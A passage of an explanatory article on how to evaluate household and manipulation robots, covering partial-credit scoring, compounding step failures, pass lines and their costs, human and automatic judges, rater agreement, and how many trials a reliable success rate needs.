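Coarse points can also give very different failures the same score. *SPECOLA* describes a simulated task in which a robot stacks three bowls and returns its arms to their starting position. The benchmark awards 100 points for the whole job, 15 for two stacked bowls and an open gripper, and 0 otherwise. All six of π0.5's failures earned 15, including one where the bowls were properly stacked but the arms had not returned and another where the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

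The size of a penalty determines how much good work can make up for harm. If each loaded item earns 10 points and each breakage loses 5, a robot that loads all six items but breaks a plate on the way scores 55, while a careful robot that loads five scores 50. Few householders would rank the first robot higher. When *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) rescored the top two policies from the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge with deductions for safety violations, scores on individual tasks fell by up to 35 per cent.

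An agent loses no credit for failures that the score doesn't measure. Scientific American reports that most of the robots in the 100-metre dash in Beijing crashed into the padded wall at the end, but a race time doesn't record that.

At the other extreme, an evaluator can make some failures cancel all credit. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that do banking work, sets the whole score to zero if an agent fails a mandatory requirement. The same rule would suit a household robot that leaves the gas on, but not one that chips a saucer, because a zero would then discard most of what the score was meant to measure.

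### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

Long tasks are hard to complete even for a robot that is good at every part of them. If a task has n steps and the robot must get all of them right, its chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting that step right, given that every earlier step went well. With 20 steps at 95 per cent each, P is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. To finish the whole task nine times in ten, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

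A robot's progress score can be much higher than its rate of full completion. *PAIR* reports the share of trials in which a robot completes everything, the share of subtasks it completes in any order, and the share of the plan it completes before its first miss. Suppose a robot carries on after mistakes and has a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 20 steps, whatever happened before. Its builder could truthfully advertise that it completes everything in 36 per cent of trials, that it completes 95 per cent of the steps on average, or that it gets through 61 per cent of the plan on average before its first miss.

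Evaluators often estimate how often a robot will finish a task by multiplying the success rates of its steps, which is right only if the steps are independent, and they may not be. Suppose a robot doing a 20-step task gets 99 per cent of steps right in good light and 91 per cent in bad light, and half the trials take place in each. It averages 95 per cent per step, so multiplying gives an estimate of about 36 per cent for the whole task. But it finishes 82 per cent of the time in good light and 15 per cent in bad, or about 48 per cent overall. The failures are concentrated in the bad-light trials, so more trials have no failures than if the failures were spread evenly.

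Recovery from errors changes the result much more. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested a robot that makes pour-over coffee. After failing at one step that involved handling the filter, the robot's ordinary policy retried and completed the step in 14 of 100 trials. Adding a component trained for recovery raised that to 94 of 100, and raised successes at a second filter step from 8 to 82.

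Suppose a robot gets each of 20 steps right at the first attempt 95 per cent of the time, and recovers from 14 per cent of its failures. Each step then succeeds 95.7 per cent of the time, and the whole task 42 per cent of the time. If the robot fails as often at the first attempt but recovers from 94 per cent of those failures, each step succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time and the whole task 94 per cent.

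That calculation assumes that a rescued step is as good as one that went well the first time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot may recover its grip on an object but hold it at an angle that makes it impossible to put down properly later. A rescue also takes time. So an evaluator has to run the whole of a long task to find out how often a robot finishes it.

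### What an average can hide

Two robots can have the same average progress score of 0.95 with very different results. One completes the whole task in 95 per cent of trials and does nothing in the rest. The other completes the first 19 of 20 steps in every trial but always fails the last, which is to close the dishwasher door and start it, so it never gets the dishes clean.

An average score limits what the success rate can be. With six equally weighted items, a failed trial can score at most 5/6. If the average is 0.9, the success rate must be between 40 per cent, where every failed trial misses a single item, and 90 per cent, where every failed trial scores 0. The range widens as the number of items grows.

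Gaps of this kind turn up in real results. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists the scores of a robot-control model on five attempts at each of ten BEHAVIOR tasks. Setting mousetraps has the higher average of these two, but the model never finished it:

| Task | Scores on five attempts | Average | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting mousetraps | 0.67, 0.67, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Turning on a radio | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 3 |

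The Shanghai team found the same gap between partial credit and completion on a larger scale. Their system's partial-credit score averaged 0.84 on a food-storage task, but it completed the task only once in ten trials. On assembling gift baskets, it averaged 0.65 and never completed the task. They report the success rate beside the average, which is the simplest way to keep the average from misleading readers. An evaluator who must publish a single number can instead give a decisive last step more weight than the others.

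### What to compare the robot with

Once there is a score, someone has to choose the pass line. Suppose the table-clearing robot completes the whole job in 84 per cent of trials. Whether that is enough depends on the comparison:

| Pass line | Figure to beat | Verdict on 84% |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed requirement | 90% | Fail |
| A person clearing the table by hand | 99% | Fail |
| A person steering the same robot | 82% | Pass |
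| The maker's previous robot | 61% | Pass |

A fixed requirement has the advantage of being known beforehand and not changing, but the number may have been chosen only because it is round. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua that the breakthrough for robots will come when one can enter an unfamiliar place and do about 80 per cent of everyday tasks on simple instructions. To test a robot against that standard, someone would first have to decide which tasks count as everyday and how often the robot must complete each one.

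Comparing the robot with a person suits a buyer who wants to know whether it can take over a chore. The evaluator should measure how well the person does the chore instead of assuming perfection. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who sets household challenges for robots, says in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that he gets a fried egg onto a plate unbroken only two times out of three, so he would almost certainly fail a test that required ten intact eggs out of ten.

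Comparing a policy with a person steering the same robot separates the policy's failures from the hardware's limits. A speaker from the company Physical Intelligence recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots under remote control could clean a whole house more than a decade ago, so the hardware was evidently capable of it. The BEHAVIOR Challenge builds this comparison into its time limit, which is based on demonstrations by people steering a simulated robot. Teams may now enter a different robot, which makes the comparison less exact. A policy that matches its human operator gets about as much out of the robot as a person can. That is useful to the engineers who trained it, but a buyer still gets a robot that leaves the job unfinished nearly one time in six.

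Comparing an agent with the previous system measures improvement, but it sets the easiest pass line to meet. The winner of the 2026 BEHAVIOR challenge completed tasks almost four times as often as the 2025 winner but still failed more than half of its trials.

### What a wrong verdict costs

A buyer can derive a pass line from what success and failure are worth. Suppose each cleared table saves a household $4 worth of time, and each failed run costs $40 on average in broken crockery, rewashing and annoyance. If the robot's success rate is p, it is worth using when

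4p > 40(1 − p)

or when p is above 40/44, about 91 per cent. If a failure cost only $4, the robot would be worth using at anything above 50 per cent.

The evaluator doesn't know p, however, only the results of some trials. Suppose half the robots on the market are good, with a success rate of 95 per cent, and half are poor, with a success rate of 80 per cent. A good robot gains the household $1.80 per evening on average, and a poor one loses it $4.80. Over 300 evenings, the household forgoes $540 if a good robot fails the test (a false fail) and loses $1,440 if a poor one passes (a false pass).

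The evaluator runs 20 trials and has to decide how many successes to require:

| Successes required | Chance of failing a good robot | Chance of passing a poor one | Average loss per robot tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 2% | 41% | $301 |
| 18 of 20 | 8% | 21% | $169 |
| 19 of 20 | 26% | 7% | $121 |
| 20 of 20 | 64% | 1% | $182 |

The last column adds the two expected losses, each weighted by a half because half the robots are good and half are poor. Requiring 19 successes gives the lowest total, even though it fails a quarter of the good robots. If only one robot in five were good, requiring all 20 would give the lowest total, because about 38 per cent of the robots that scored exactly 19 would be poor, and the loss from passing a poor robot is nearly three times the loss from failing a good one.

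The answer depends on the prices in this example, which are invented, and on whose money is at stake. The household pays for a false pass, while much of the cost of a false fail falls on the maker, in lost sales. Even an honest maker will therefore tend to set the line lower than a householder would. Where a failure can injure strangers, as on a public road, neither the maker nor the householder should set the line alone.

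### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of chores for robots. It has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task, and the tasks range from wiping a counter to peeling an orange. An entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken, and the first to succeed won the medal.

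Some success conditions were fairly exact. A robot cleaning a window had to spray it three times and leave no ugly streaks. Others required more judgment, such as a T-shirt that had to end up "tolerably folded", and Holson reserved the right to be arbitrary about entries that missed the spirit of the challenge. Holson had once programmed a robot to get through the kind of self-closing door used for the gold medal, but it didn't qualify under the same rules because it took more than four minutes, needed a special doorstop, and had no public video.

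Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* presented the company's attempts at the gold-medal tasks in three events and the silver-medal tasks in the other two. The company's robot could not do the remaining gold tasks as set. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel the orange only with a metal tool, which the company acknowledged was against the rules.

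Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence's robot with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company's own account shows ten tasks that it counts as solved and one, the orange, that it doesn't. The key task is harder to judge. Under the original rules, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to get the right key into the lock without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. Holson seems to have accepted that, but he later listed a one-handed version, with the key dropped into the gripper, as still unclaimed.

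The medals show only that a robot completed each task at least once, because the contest asked for one good video and set no limit on the number of takes. The company's policies succeeded in 52 per cent of trials on average, with average progress of 72 per cent, and the company said they were often inconsistent. A robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, so it would easily pass this test but fall far short of the household's 91 per cent line. Holson told Scientific American that the robots might not cope with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

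Counting only the best of several attempts can greatly raise a success rate. On the BEHAVIOR tasks, He and colleagues' system completed 40.9 per cent of trials. When they picked the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past evaluations, the figure was 79.5 per cent. They label the higher figure as cherry-picked, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids teams to submit results selected this way.

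Holson changed the rules for a second round. Some readers had complained that a robot could satisfy the cleaning tasks by waving a sponge, so a new task requires it to clean up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. Holson also dropped the requirement for normal-speed video because companies kept speeding up their footage. The time limit still applies, so a judge now has to work out how much each video has been sped up.

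### Scores alone, or a verdict too

Some evaluators prefer to publish scores without a verdict. A pass line discards information, since a robot that misses it by one trial in 20 gets the same "fail" as one that never moved. It also applies the same tolerance for failure to every user. A canteen with steel plates can accept far more dropped dishes than a household with heirlooms, and neither can tell from a "pass" whether the robot drops too many for its purposes. Xu and colleagues argue that evaluation should diagnose what a policy gets wrong instead of ranking it, because two policies with the same success rate may need different repairs. Comparing policies by progress scores can also take fewer trials, according to experiments that *SPECOLA* cites.

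These arguments are persuasive for an engineer who is choosing between two versions of a policy and doesn't need a verdict. But a buyer has to decide whether to buy the robot, and an average score of 0.683 doesn't establish whether it is safe to leave the robot working unattended. Without a published pass line, each buyer will set their own, probably after seeing the result, and makers can quote whichever figure looks best. Physical Intelligence voluntarily published its 52 per cent figure alongside its 72 per cent figure.

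A pass line also makes it possible to show that a claim about a robot is wrong. Liu Weiliang, an official in Beijing's economic bureau, told Xinhua that a robot's performance at the Games "provides evidence of commercial viability", but nobody had stated what score would be evidence against it. Liu's colleague Jiang Guangzhi expects many of the contest rules to become technical standards. For that to happen, someone will have to decide how many points a robot can lose for setting a timer badly before it is unfit to work in a restaurant.

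Publishing both the verdict and the trial scores takes very little extra work. The evaluator can set the pass line and the assumed costs before the trials, then release every trial's score with the verdict. A canteen manager who thinks a failed run costs $5 instead of the assumed $40 can then redo the calculation, and may reasonably buy a robot that failed the test.

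## Who judges whether the task was done

A few marking errors can change whether a robot passes. If the pass mark is 18 successes in 20 trials and a robot succeeds in 16, it will pass if two of its failures are marked as successes. The evaluator therefore has to decide who or what judges each trial, and find out how often that judge is wrong.

### Operators, video raters and programs

The operator, who runs the robot and resets the scene, can mark each trial on the spot. A rater who wasn't in the room can mark a video of it later. A program can also mark the video, or check the objects' exact positions if the trial took place in a simulator.

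| Judge | Can check | Can miss | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The whole scene, from any side | Events while watching the robot for safety | Favouring their own robot; changing standards over a long day |
| Video rater | The recording, as often as needed | Anything hidden from the camera | Guessing about depth or contact |
| Program in a simulator | Exact positions and forces | Anything its rule leaves out | Applying a bad rule to every trial |
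| Program watching video | The frames it receives | Events between frames; small gaps | Passing unclear runs |

Chen's RoboJev, the program that judges robot videos, receives ten frames from the main camera. If those frames were spread evenly over the dishwasher trial, they would be about a minute apart, so probably none would show the person nudging the plate.

Some projects use different judges for different trials. Zhang and colleagues tested the robot that packs a soft toy. They had people judge the real trials, while a program judged the simulated ones from the simulator's internal data. A difference between the real and simulated success rates could therefore come partly from the difference in judges.

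When an operator has an interest in the result, one remedy is to have someone else check it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that ManipulationNet, a set of physical challenges for robots, has a central committee verify every submitted performance. Another remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the judge which policy produced the behaviour.

### Operators who don't know which policy they are running

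In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), the evaluators who operated the robots did not know which policies they were running. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm to compare seven general-purpose policies. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers running them. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, ran the first policy, restored the scene as exactly as possible and ran the second.

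The evaluator gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, based on the furthest point the robot reached. They also said which run they preferred, using any criteria they chose, and explained why in writing.

The blinding mattered because some evaluators had a stake in the outcome. Karl Pertsch, who helped lead the project and ran some of the evaluations, was also first author of the paper behind π0-FAST-DROID, the policy that performed best. The result is more credible because he and the other evaluators didn't know when they were running that policy. They also chose each task without knowing which policies would attempt it, so they couldn't pick one that suited a favourite.

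Even with the names hidden, an experienced evaluator might have learned to recognise one of the seven policies by its behaviour, because it often failed to move at all. Organisers can check for this by asking evaluators to guess which policies they have just run. Blinding also doesn't stop evaluators from entering random or dishonest marks, a risk that Atreya and colleagues say they have not investigated.

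### From preferences to a ranking

The evaluators made 612 paired comparisons. The standard way to turn such results into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo system for rating chess players. It gives each policy an ability, θ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If A beats B 75 per cent of the time, their abilities differ by 1.1. If B also beats C 75 per cent of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 90 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the abilities that make the observed results most likely.

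This model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but in RoboArena each evaluator invented their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore sorted comparisons into groups of tasks, t, and used a different formula:

P(A beats B) = Σ νₜ × qA,ₜ × (1 − qB,ₜ)

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons that belong to group t, and qA,ₜ is the chance that A completes a task in that group. This chance depends on A's general ability, the group's difficulty and any strength or weakness A has in that group. Each term is the chance that A completes the task and B doesn't.

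Suppose policy A completes 70 per cent of tasks in a moderately difficult group and policy B completes 40 per cent. A alone succeeds in 42 per cent of comparisons, and B alone in 12 per cent. In an easy group, the same difference in ability might give success rates of 98.5 and 95 per cent. Only one policy would succeed in about 6 per cent of those comparisons, so easy tasks provide much less evidence about which policy is better.

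The software uses the preferences to estimate which group each comparison belongs to, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to fit, and repeats. With seven policies and the default 60 groups, it must estimate more than 500 numbers from 612 comparisons, so it relies on a penalty that keeps the policies' numbers close to zero unless the data strongly support other values.

To test the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in all. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress in these runs and used this ranking as the reference. Paired comparisons produced a ranking closer to the reference than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the reference used the same tasks and evaluators as the paired comparisons, which gave them an advantage.

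### When both robots finish

The preference and the progress scores disagreed in 11 per cent of the comparisons, or about 67. In these, the evaluator either gave both runs the same score but preferred one, or preferred the run with the lower score.

In one comparison, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both robots took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that put it down beside the bowl because that seemed more natural. A third evaluator preferred a robot that moved decisively over one that had solved the task "by chance after multiple attempts".

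These preferences reflect several things besides success. Finishing on the first try saves time and protects fragile objects. Putting something in a natural place does what the person wanted but didn't say in the instruction. The remark about chance is a prediction that the robot would do worse next time, which may be correct but is hard to judge from one run.

Evaluators can also prefer one robot over another when neither does what it was told. Two robots were told to push a cup, but both picked it up and put it down. The evaluator preferred the one that then returned to its starting position over the one that kept grabbing the cup. A policy could win every comparison this way without completing a task.

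A preference is useful for choosing between policies, but it can't establish that either passed. When both robots finish, a preference also fits the ranking formula poorly, because the formula treats a win as a sign that one policy succeeded and the other failed. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting rankings from both preferences and progress scores.

### Replay a person, then let the agent continue

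Agents that take instructions from people raise another difficulty, because people adapt to the agent they are judging. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) studied a simulated house in which one player gives instructions or asks questions and another responds. People played live with each agent and marked it, which took about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent. They gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which made the agents' scores harder to compare.

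The team's solution was to start every agent from the same recorded moments. They chose 160 scenarios from recordings of two people playing together. In each one, the software replays the recording, with the agent's character repeating what the human did. At a set point, often just after an instruction, the agent takes over and acts alone for a fixed time. A rater then watches the video and marks the first moment of success or failure.

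In one scenario, the instruction was to touch a particular candle with a pillow. One agent did so, while another picked up the wrong candle and touched it to a cushion. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, which gave 1,600 videos to mark.

This method took less than a sixth of the human time of live evaluation and gave every agent the same instructions. Its ranking of agents correlated with the live ranking at 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation for scripted tasks marked by a program was 0.64. The scripted tasks were also laborious to write, since someone had to specify, for example, how high an agent must raise each object for it to count as lifted.

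To detect careless marking or drifting standards, the team mixed in videos whose correct marks they already knew. Raters achieved almost 90 per cent balanced accuracy on these. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge marks correctly, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Partly because some raters failed people for minor faults, the average human player scored only about 73 per cent on the scenarios and would have failed a test with a pass line of 80 per cent.

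The method also can't test a real conversation or handing an object to someone, because nobody is there to respond once the agent takes over. It requires restoring the world to exactly the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. And because raters mark the first success, they would pass the dishwasher run despite the toppled cup.

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), raters had already skipped through recordings of agents and marked when they succeeded. A follow-up to the DeepMind study, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), used 162 harder scenarios, taken from sessions in which people had tried to think of instructions the agent would fail to carry out. Agents trained to succeed at six scripted tasks did poorly on these scenarios, presumably because they couldn't cope with the variety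 of things people ask for.

### Agreement between raters

Most evaluators have no videos with known answers, but they can have two people mark the same trials. Suppose two raters each watch 100 dishwasher runs:

| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: pass** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Rater 1: fail** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 runs, which sounds good. But both pass nearly everything, so they would agree often even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this:

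κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Two raters who each pass 90 per cent of runs at random would both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent, so pₑ is 0.82:

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these two raters barely agree about which runs failed. If each had passed half the runs and they had still agreed on 84, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68.

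Kappa depends strongly on how common failures are, so an evaluator should publish the whole table beside it. A low value may mean that a rater is careless or that the rule is vague, as it was when researchers disagreed about the ice-pouring robot. Watching the 16 disputed runs together would help the raters find out which.

Agreement also doesn't show that the raters are right. Two people who watch the same video will both miss a cup hidden behind the robot's arm. Navasardyan and colleagues found an extreme case with two automatic judges. Both programs misjudged 82 per cent of the runs that at least one of them misjudged, because both labelled almost every run a failure.

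### How often automatic judges are wrong

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to decide whether a robot succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77 per cent balanced accuracy. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

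The judges did well when they only had to identify which object had moved. They did much worse when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On one set of assembly tasks, none scored above 60 per cent. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't fix this.

Gemini's average rose by 2.3 points when it first picked out the part of the scene that would show whether the task was done and then judged an enlarged view of that part. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A vote among the three best judges scored only about two points higher than the best judge alone.

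A judge's high score on a single source may not carry over to others. RoboJev reached 95.2 per cent on 268 attempts by one model of robot. *Guardian* (2025) presents another specialised judge that correctly identified 91 per cent of successful runs and 76 per cent of failed ones on its developers' test sets, for a balanced accuracy of 83.5 per cent. In *FailBench*, Guardian scored 85 per cent on one of the sources its developers had built, but 53 per cent on the assembly tasks and 63 per cent overall. RoboJev might lose less accuracy on unfamiliar robots, but a test on one model of robot can't show that.

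The effect of such errors depends on how good the robot is. A judge with Guardian's rates of 91 and 76 per cent would pass 24 per cent of failed runs:

| Robot's real success rate | Success rate the judge reports | Share of the judge's passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 100% |
| 20% | 37% | 51% |
| 50% | 58% | 21% |
| 90% | 84% | 3% |

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can correct the reported success rate. The reported rate is 0.24 plus 0.67 times the real rate, so a reported rate of 37.4 per cent corresponds to a real rate of (0.374 − 0.24) / 0.67, or 20 per cent. This works only if the error rates are the same for the new robot and task, and *FailBench* shows how much they can vary. The correction also can't identify which passes were wrong.

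A robot's own report of success can also be unreliable. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated runs flagged as successes on each of two tasks. In fact, 238 of the runs that involved transferring an object had failed, as had 159 of those that involved inserting one. The researchers had varied the objects' positions and friction, so the rates might be quite different in another set-up.

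### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

Two 2026 studies found that automatic judges can rank policies very accurately. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this without video of the robot completing its run. They used a world model, a program that predicts what will happen next, to generate a video of the rest of a RoboArena session from its opening camera image and the actions the policy took. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then judged whether the robot in that video had succeeded.

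Tu and colleagues did this for six policies in 90 sessions each. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.4 percentage points on average. The predicted ranking matched the real one, except that it tied two policies whose real totals differed by one success.

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ranked six policies by preference instead. They built simulated copies of seven real tabletop tasks and recorded videos of versions of the policies trained for the simulator. A vision-language model described each video, including how smoothly the robot moved and how far it got, then compared the descriptions in pairs and had to choose one from each pair. Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into scores. Across the eight vision-language models they tried, the scores had an average correlation of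 0.978 with real success rates.

They also compared the models' individual choices with the majority view of three people on 200 pairs of videos. The models agreed with the people 82.9 per cent of the time on LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks. On the copies of the real tasks, the reported average is 91.9 per cent, although the eight figures listed average 90.9. Since guessing would be right half the time, agreement of 82.9 and 90.9 per cent corresponds to kappas of roughly 0.66 and 0.82. Reversing the order of the two videos changed the models' choice in 8.5 per cent of cases. Random ordering evens this out over many comparisons, but it can't make a single choice reliable.

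A high correlation across six policies can be easy to achieve. In *R2S-Eval*, three policies actually succeeded in 54 to 66 per cent of trials and the other three in 2 to 7 per cent. A judge that could only label each policy "strong" or "weak" would reach a correlation of 0.99, slightly higher than the models' average.

A judge's reported success rates can correlate perfectly with the real rates even if the judge makes many mistakes. In the table above, the reported rates rise in a straight line with the real rates, so the correlation is 1 and the judge ranks every robot correctly. But for a robot that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, about half of the judge's passes are wrong.

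That judge's reported rates are far too high for weak robots, whereas Tu and colleagues' predictions were close to the real rates. But a reported rate can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, because wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. Suppose a policy succeeds in 30 of 90 sessions, and the judge fails ten of those successes and passes ten failures. The reported total is still 30 successes, although 20 verdicts are wrong. The average error of 2.4 points means that wrong passes and wrong fails differed by a total of 13 across the six policies, so at least 13 of the 540 verdicts were wrong, but the number could be much higher.

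An engineer choosing among six policies may not mind some wrong verdicts, because only the totals matter. But each verdict needs to be right if a robot uses it to decide whether to try again, or if a researcher uses it to reward a policy during training. RoboArena's evaluators had already marked the real runs, so Tu and colleagues could count how many of the 540 verdicts matched the evaluators' marks.

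## How many trials a verdict needs

An evaluator who judges one run correctly still learns very little about the next one. After a single success, the evaluator can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the robot succeeds at least 5 per cent of the time, because a robot with a 5 per cent success rate would still pass its first run one time in 20. An evaluator needs repeated trials to call a robot reliable, often far more than researchers usually run.

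### What the success rate is a rate of

A success rate depends on the starting states, objects and rooms it averages over. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average over a distribution of starting states, with each trial drawing one state at random. In the paper, a robot cleaned up a spill in 80 per cent of 50 trials with a towel and mug like those in its training data. With a checkered towel and a taller mug, the same policy succeeded in 28 per cent of trials.

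Starting positions matter as well. One of the shirt-folding policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, five from each of five starting arrangements. It succeeded in every trial from three of the arrangements, but in only three of the ten trials from the other two. An evaluator who used only the three easy arrangements would have reported a success rate of 100 per cent, and one who used only the two hard ones would have reported 30 per cent.

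The evaluator of the table-clearing robot should therefore say which dishes and kitchens the rate covers and how they chose the starting positions. The number of different objects can matter more than the number of trials. A hundred trials with the same five mugs are much better evidence about those mugs than about mugs in general. Gao and colleagues warn that trials may also be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a long continuous run. The calculations below assume independent trials, so they usually understate the uncertainty when trials are correlated.

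### What 18 successes in 20 trials show

Suppose the robot clears the table in 18 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. At a true rate of 68 per cent, the robot would succeed 18 or more times in only 2.5 per cent of such 20-trial tests. At 99 per cent, it would succeed 18 or fewer times about as rarely. If evaluators calculate intervals this way in many experiments, at least 95 per cent of them will contain the true rate.

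The interval narrows slowly as the number of trials grows:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

In the earlier example, the robot was worth using if it succeeded more than 91 per cent of the time, and none of these results is enough to tell whether it does.

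A common approximation puts the interval at the observed rate plus or minus

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. Halving the width therefore takes four times as many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten trials per task and notes that this gives a margin of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50 per cent. It therefore reports only combined results, and recommends at least 100 trials per task to anyone who wants to compare policies on individual tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also arrives at about 100 trials, which guarantee a margin of roughly ten points or less.

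The approximation is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. For nine successes in ten, it gives a range of 71 to 109 per cent. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end is much too high, since the exact interval starts at 55 per cent.

### Trials without a failure

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the robot meets a minimum needs the lower end of the interval. If a robot's true success rate is 95 per cent, its chance of n successes in a row is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so 59 trials without a failure show, at 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 95 per cent. Showing at least 99 per cent at the same confidence takes 299. Lower confidence takes fewer trials, and *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies policies trained by trial and error, needs about 45 to show a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

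A rule that allows no failures rejects many good robots. One that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. The evaluator can instead allow a few failures and run more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show at least 95% success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 10 | 336 |

In each row, a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. For a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of passing rises to about 93 per cent if the evaluator runs 153 trials and allows three failures.

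The closer a robot's failure rate is to the pass threshold, the more trials it takes to tell whether the robot passes. A robot that fails 3 per cent of its trials needs about 340 to show that its failure rate is below 5 per cent, and one that fails 4 per cent needs more than 1,300.

### What researchers usually report

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues put the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting. If a robot has no failures in 10 trials, its true success rate is at least 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That minimum rises to 86 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 95 per cent after 60. Most robots fail sometimes, so the minimum their results support is lower.

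In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained that papers often gave a success rate with little or no information about the number of trials, how each trial started or what counted as success. They asked researchers to report all of these, along with when the trials took place and how the robot failed. They also recommended alternating between policies within a session, without the evaluator knowing which one is running.

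One of their examples shows why a success rate should be reported with the number of trials. One pancake-flipping policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Assuming at the outset that every success rate was equally likely, they calculated an 11 per cent chance that the second policy was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that chance would be negligible. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* agrees with their advice but objects that it sets no minimum number of trials.

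Practice has changed slowly. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports the same habits in research on robot hands. Gao and colleagues cite an audit that found many of the improvements claimed on LIBERO, a simulated household benchmark, were not statistically significant.

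There are exceptions. *RoboPSer* (2026), which taught a robot hand to spin pens, gives 95 per cent intervals for its results. In some conditions it ran 10 to 40 trials instead of 50 to limit wear and overheating. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows the reporting rules of a 2025 study by the Toyota Research Institute.

### The Toyota study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) is a good example of how to compare policies. The team tested whether a robot learns a task better if it has already learned many others. They trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained it further on one task at a time, and compared each resulting policy with one trained on that task alone. The comparison took 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

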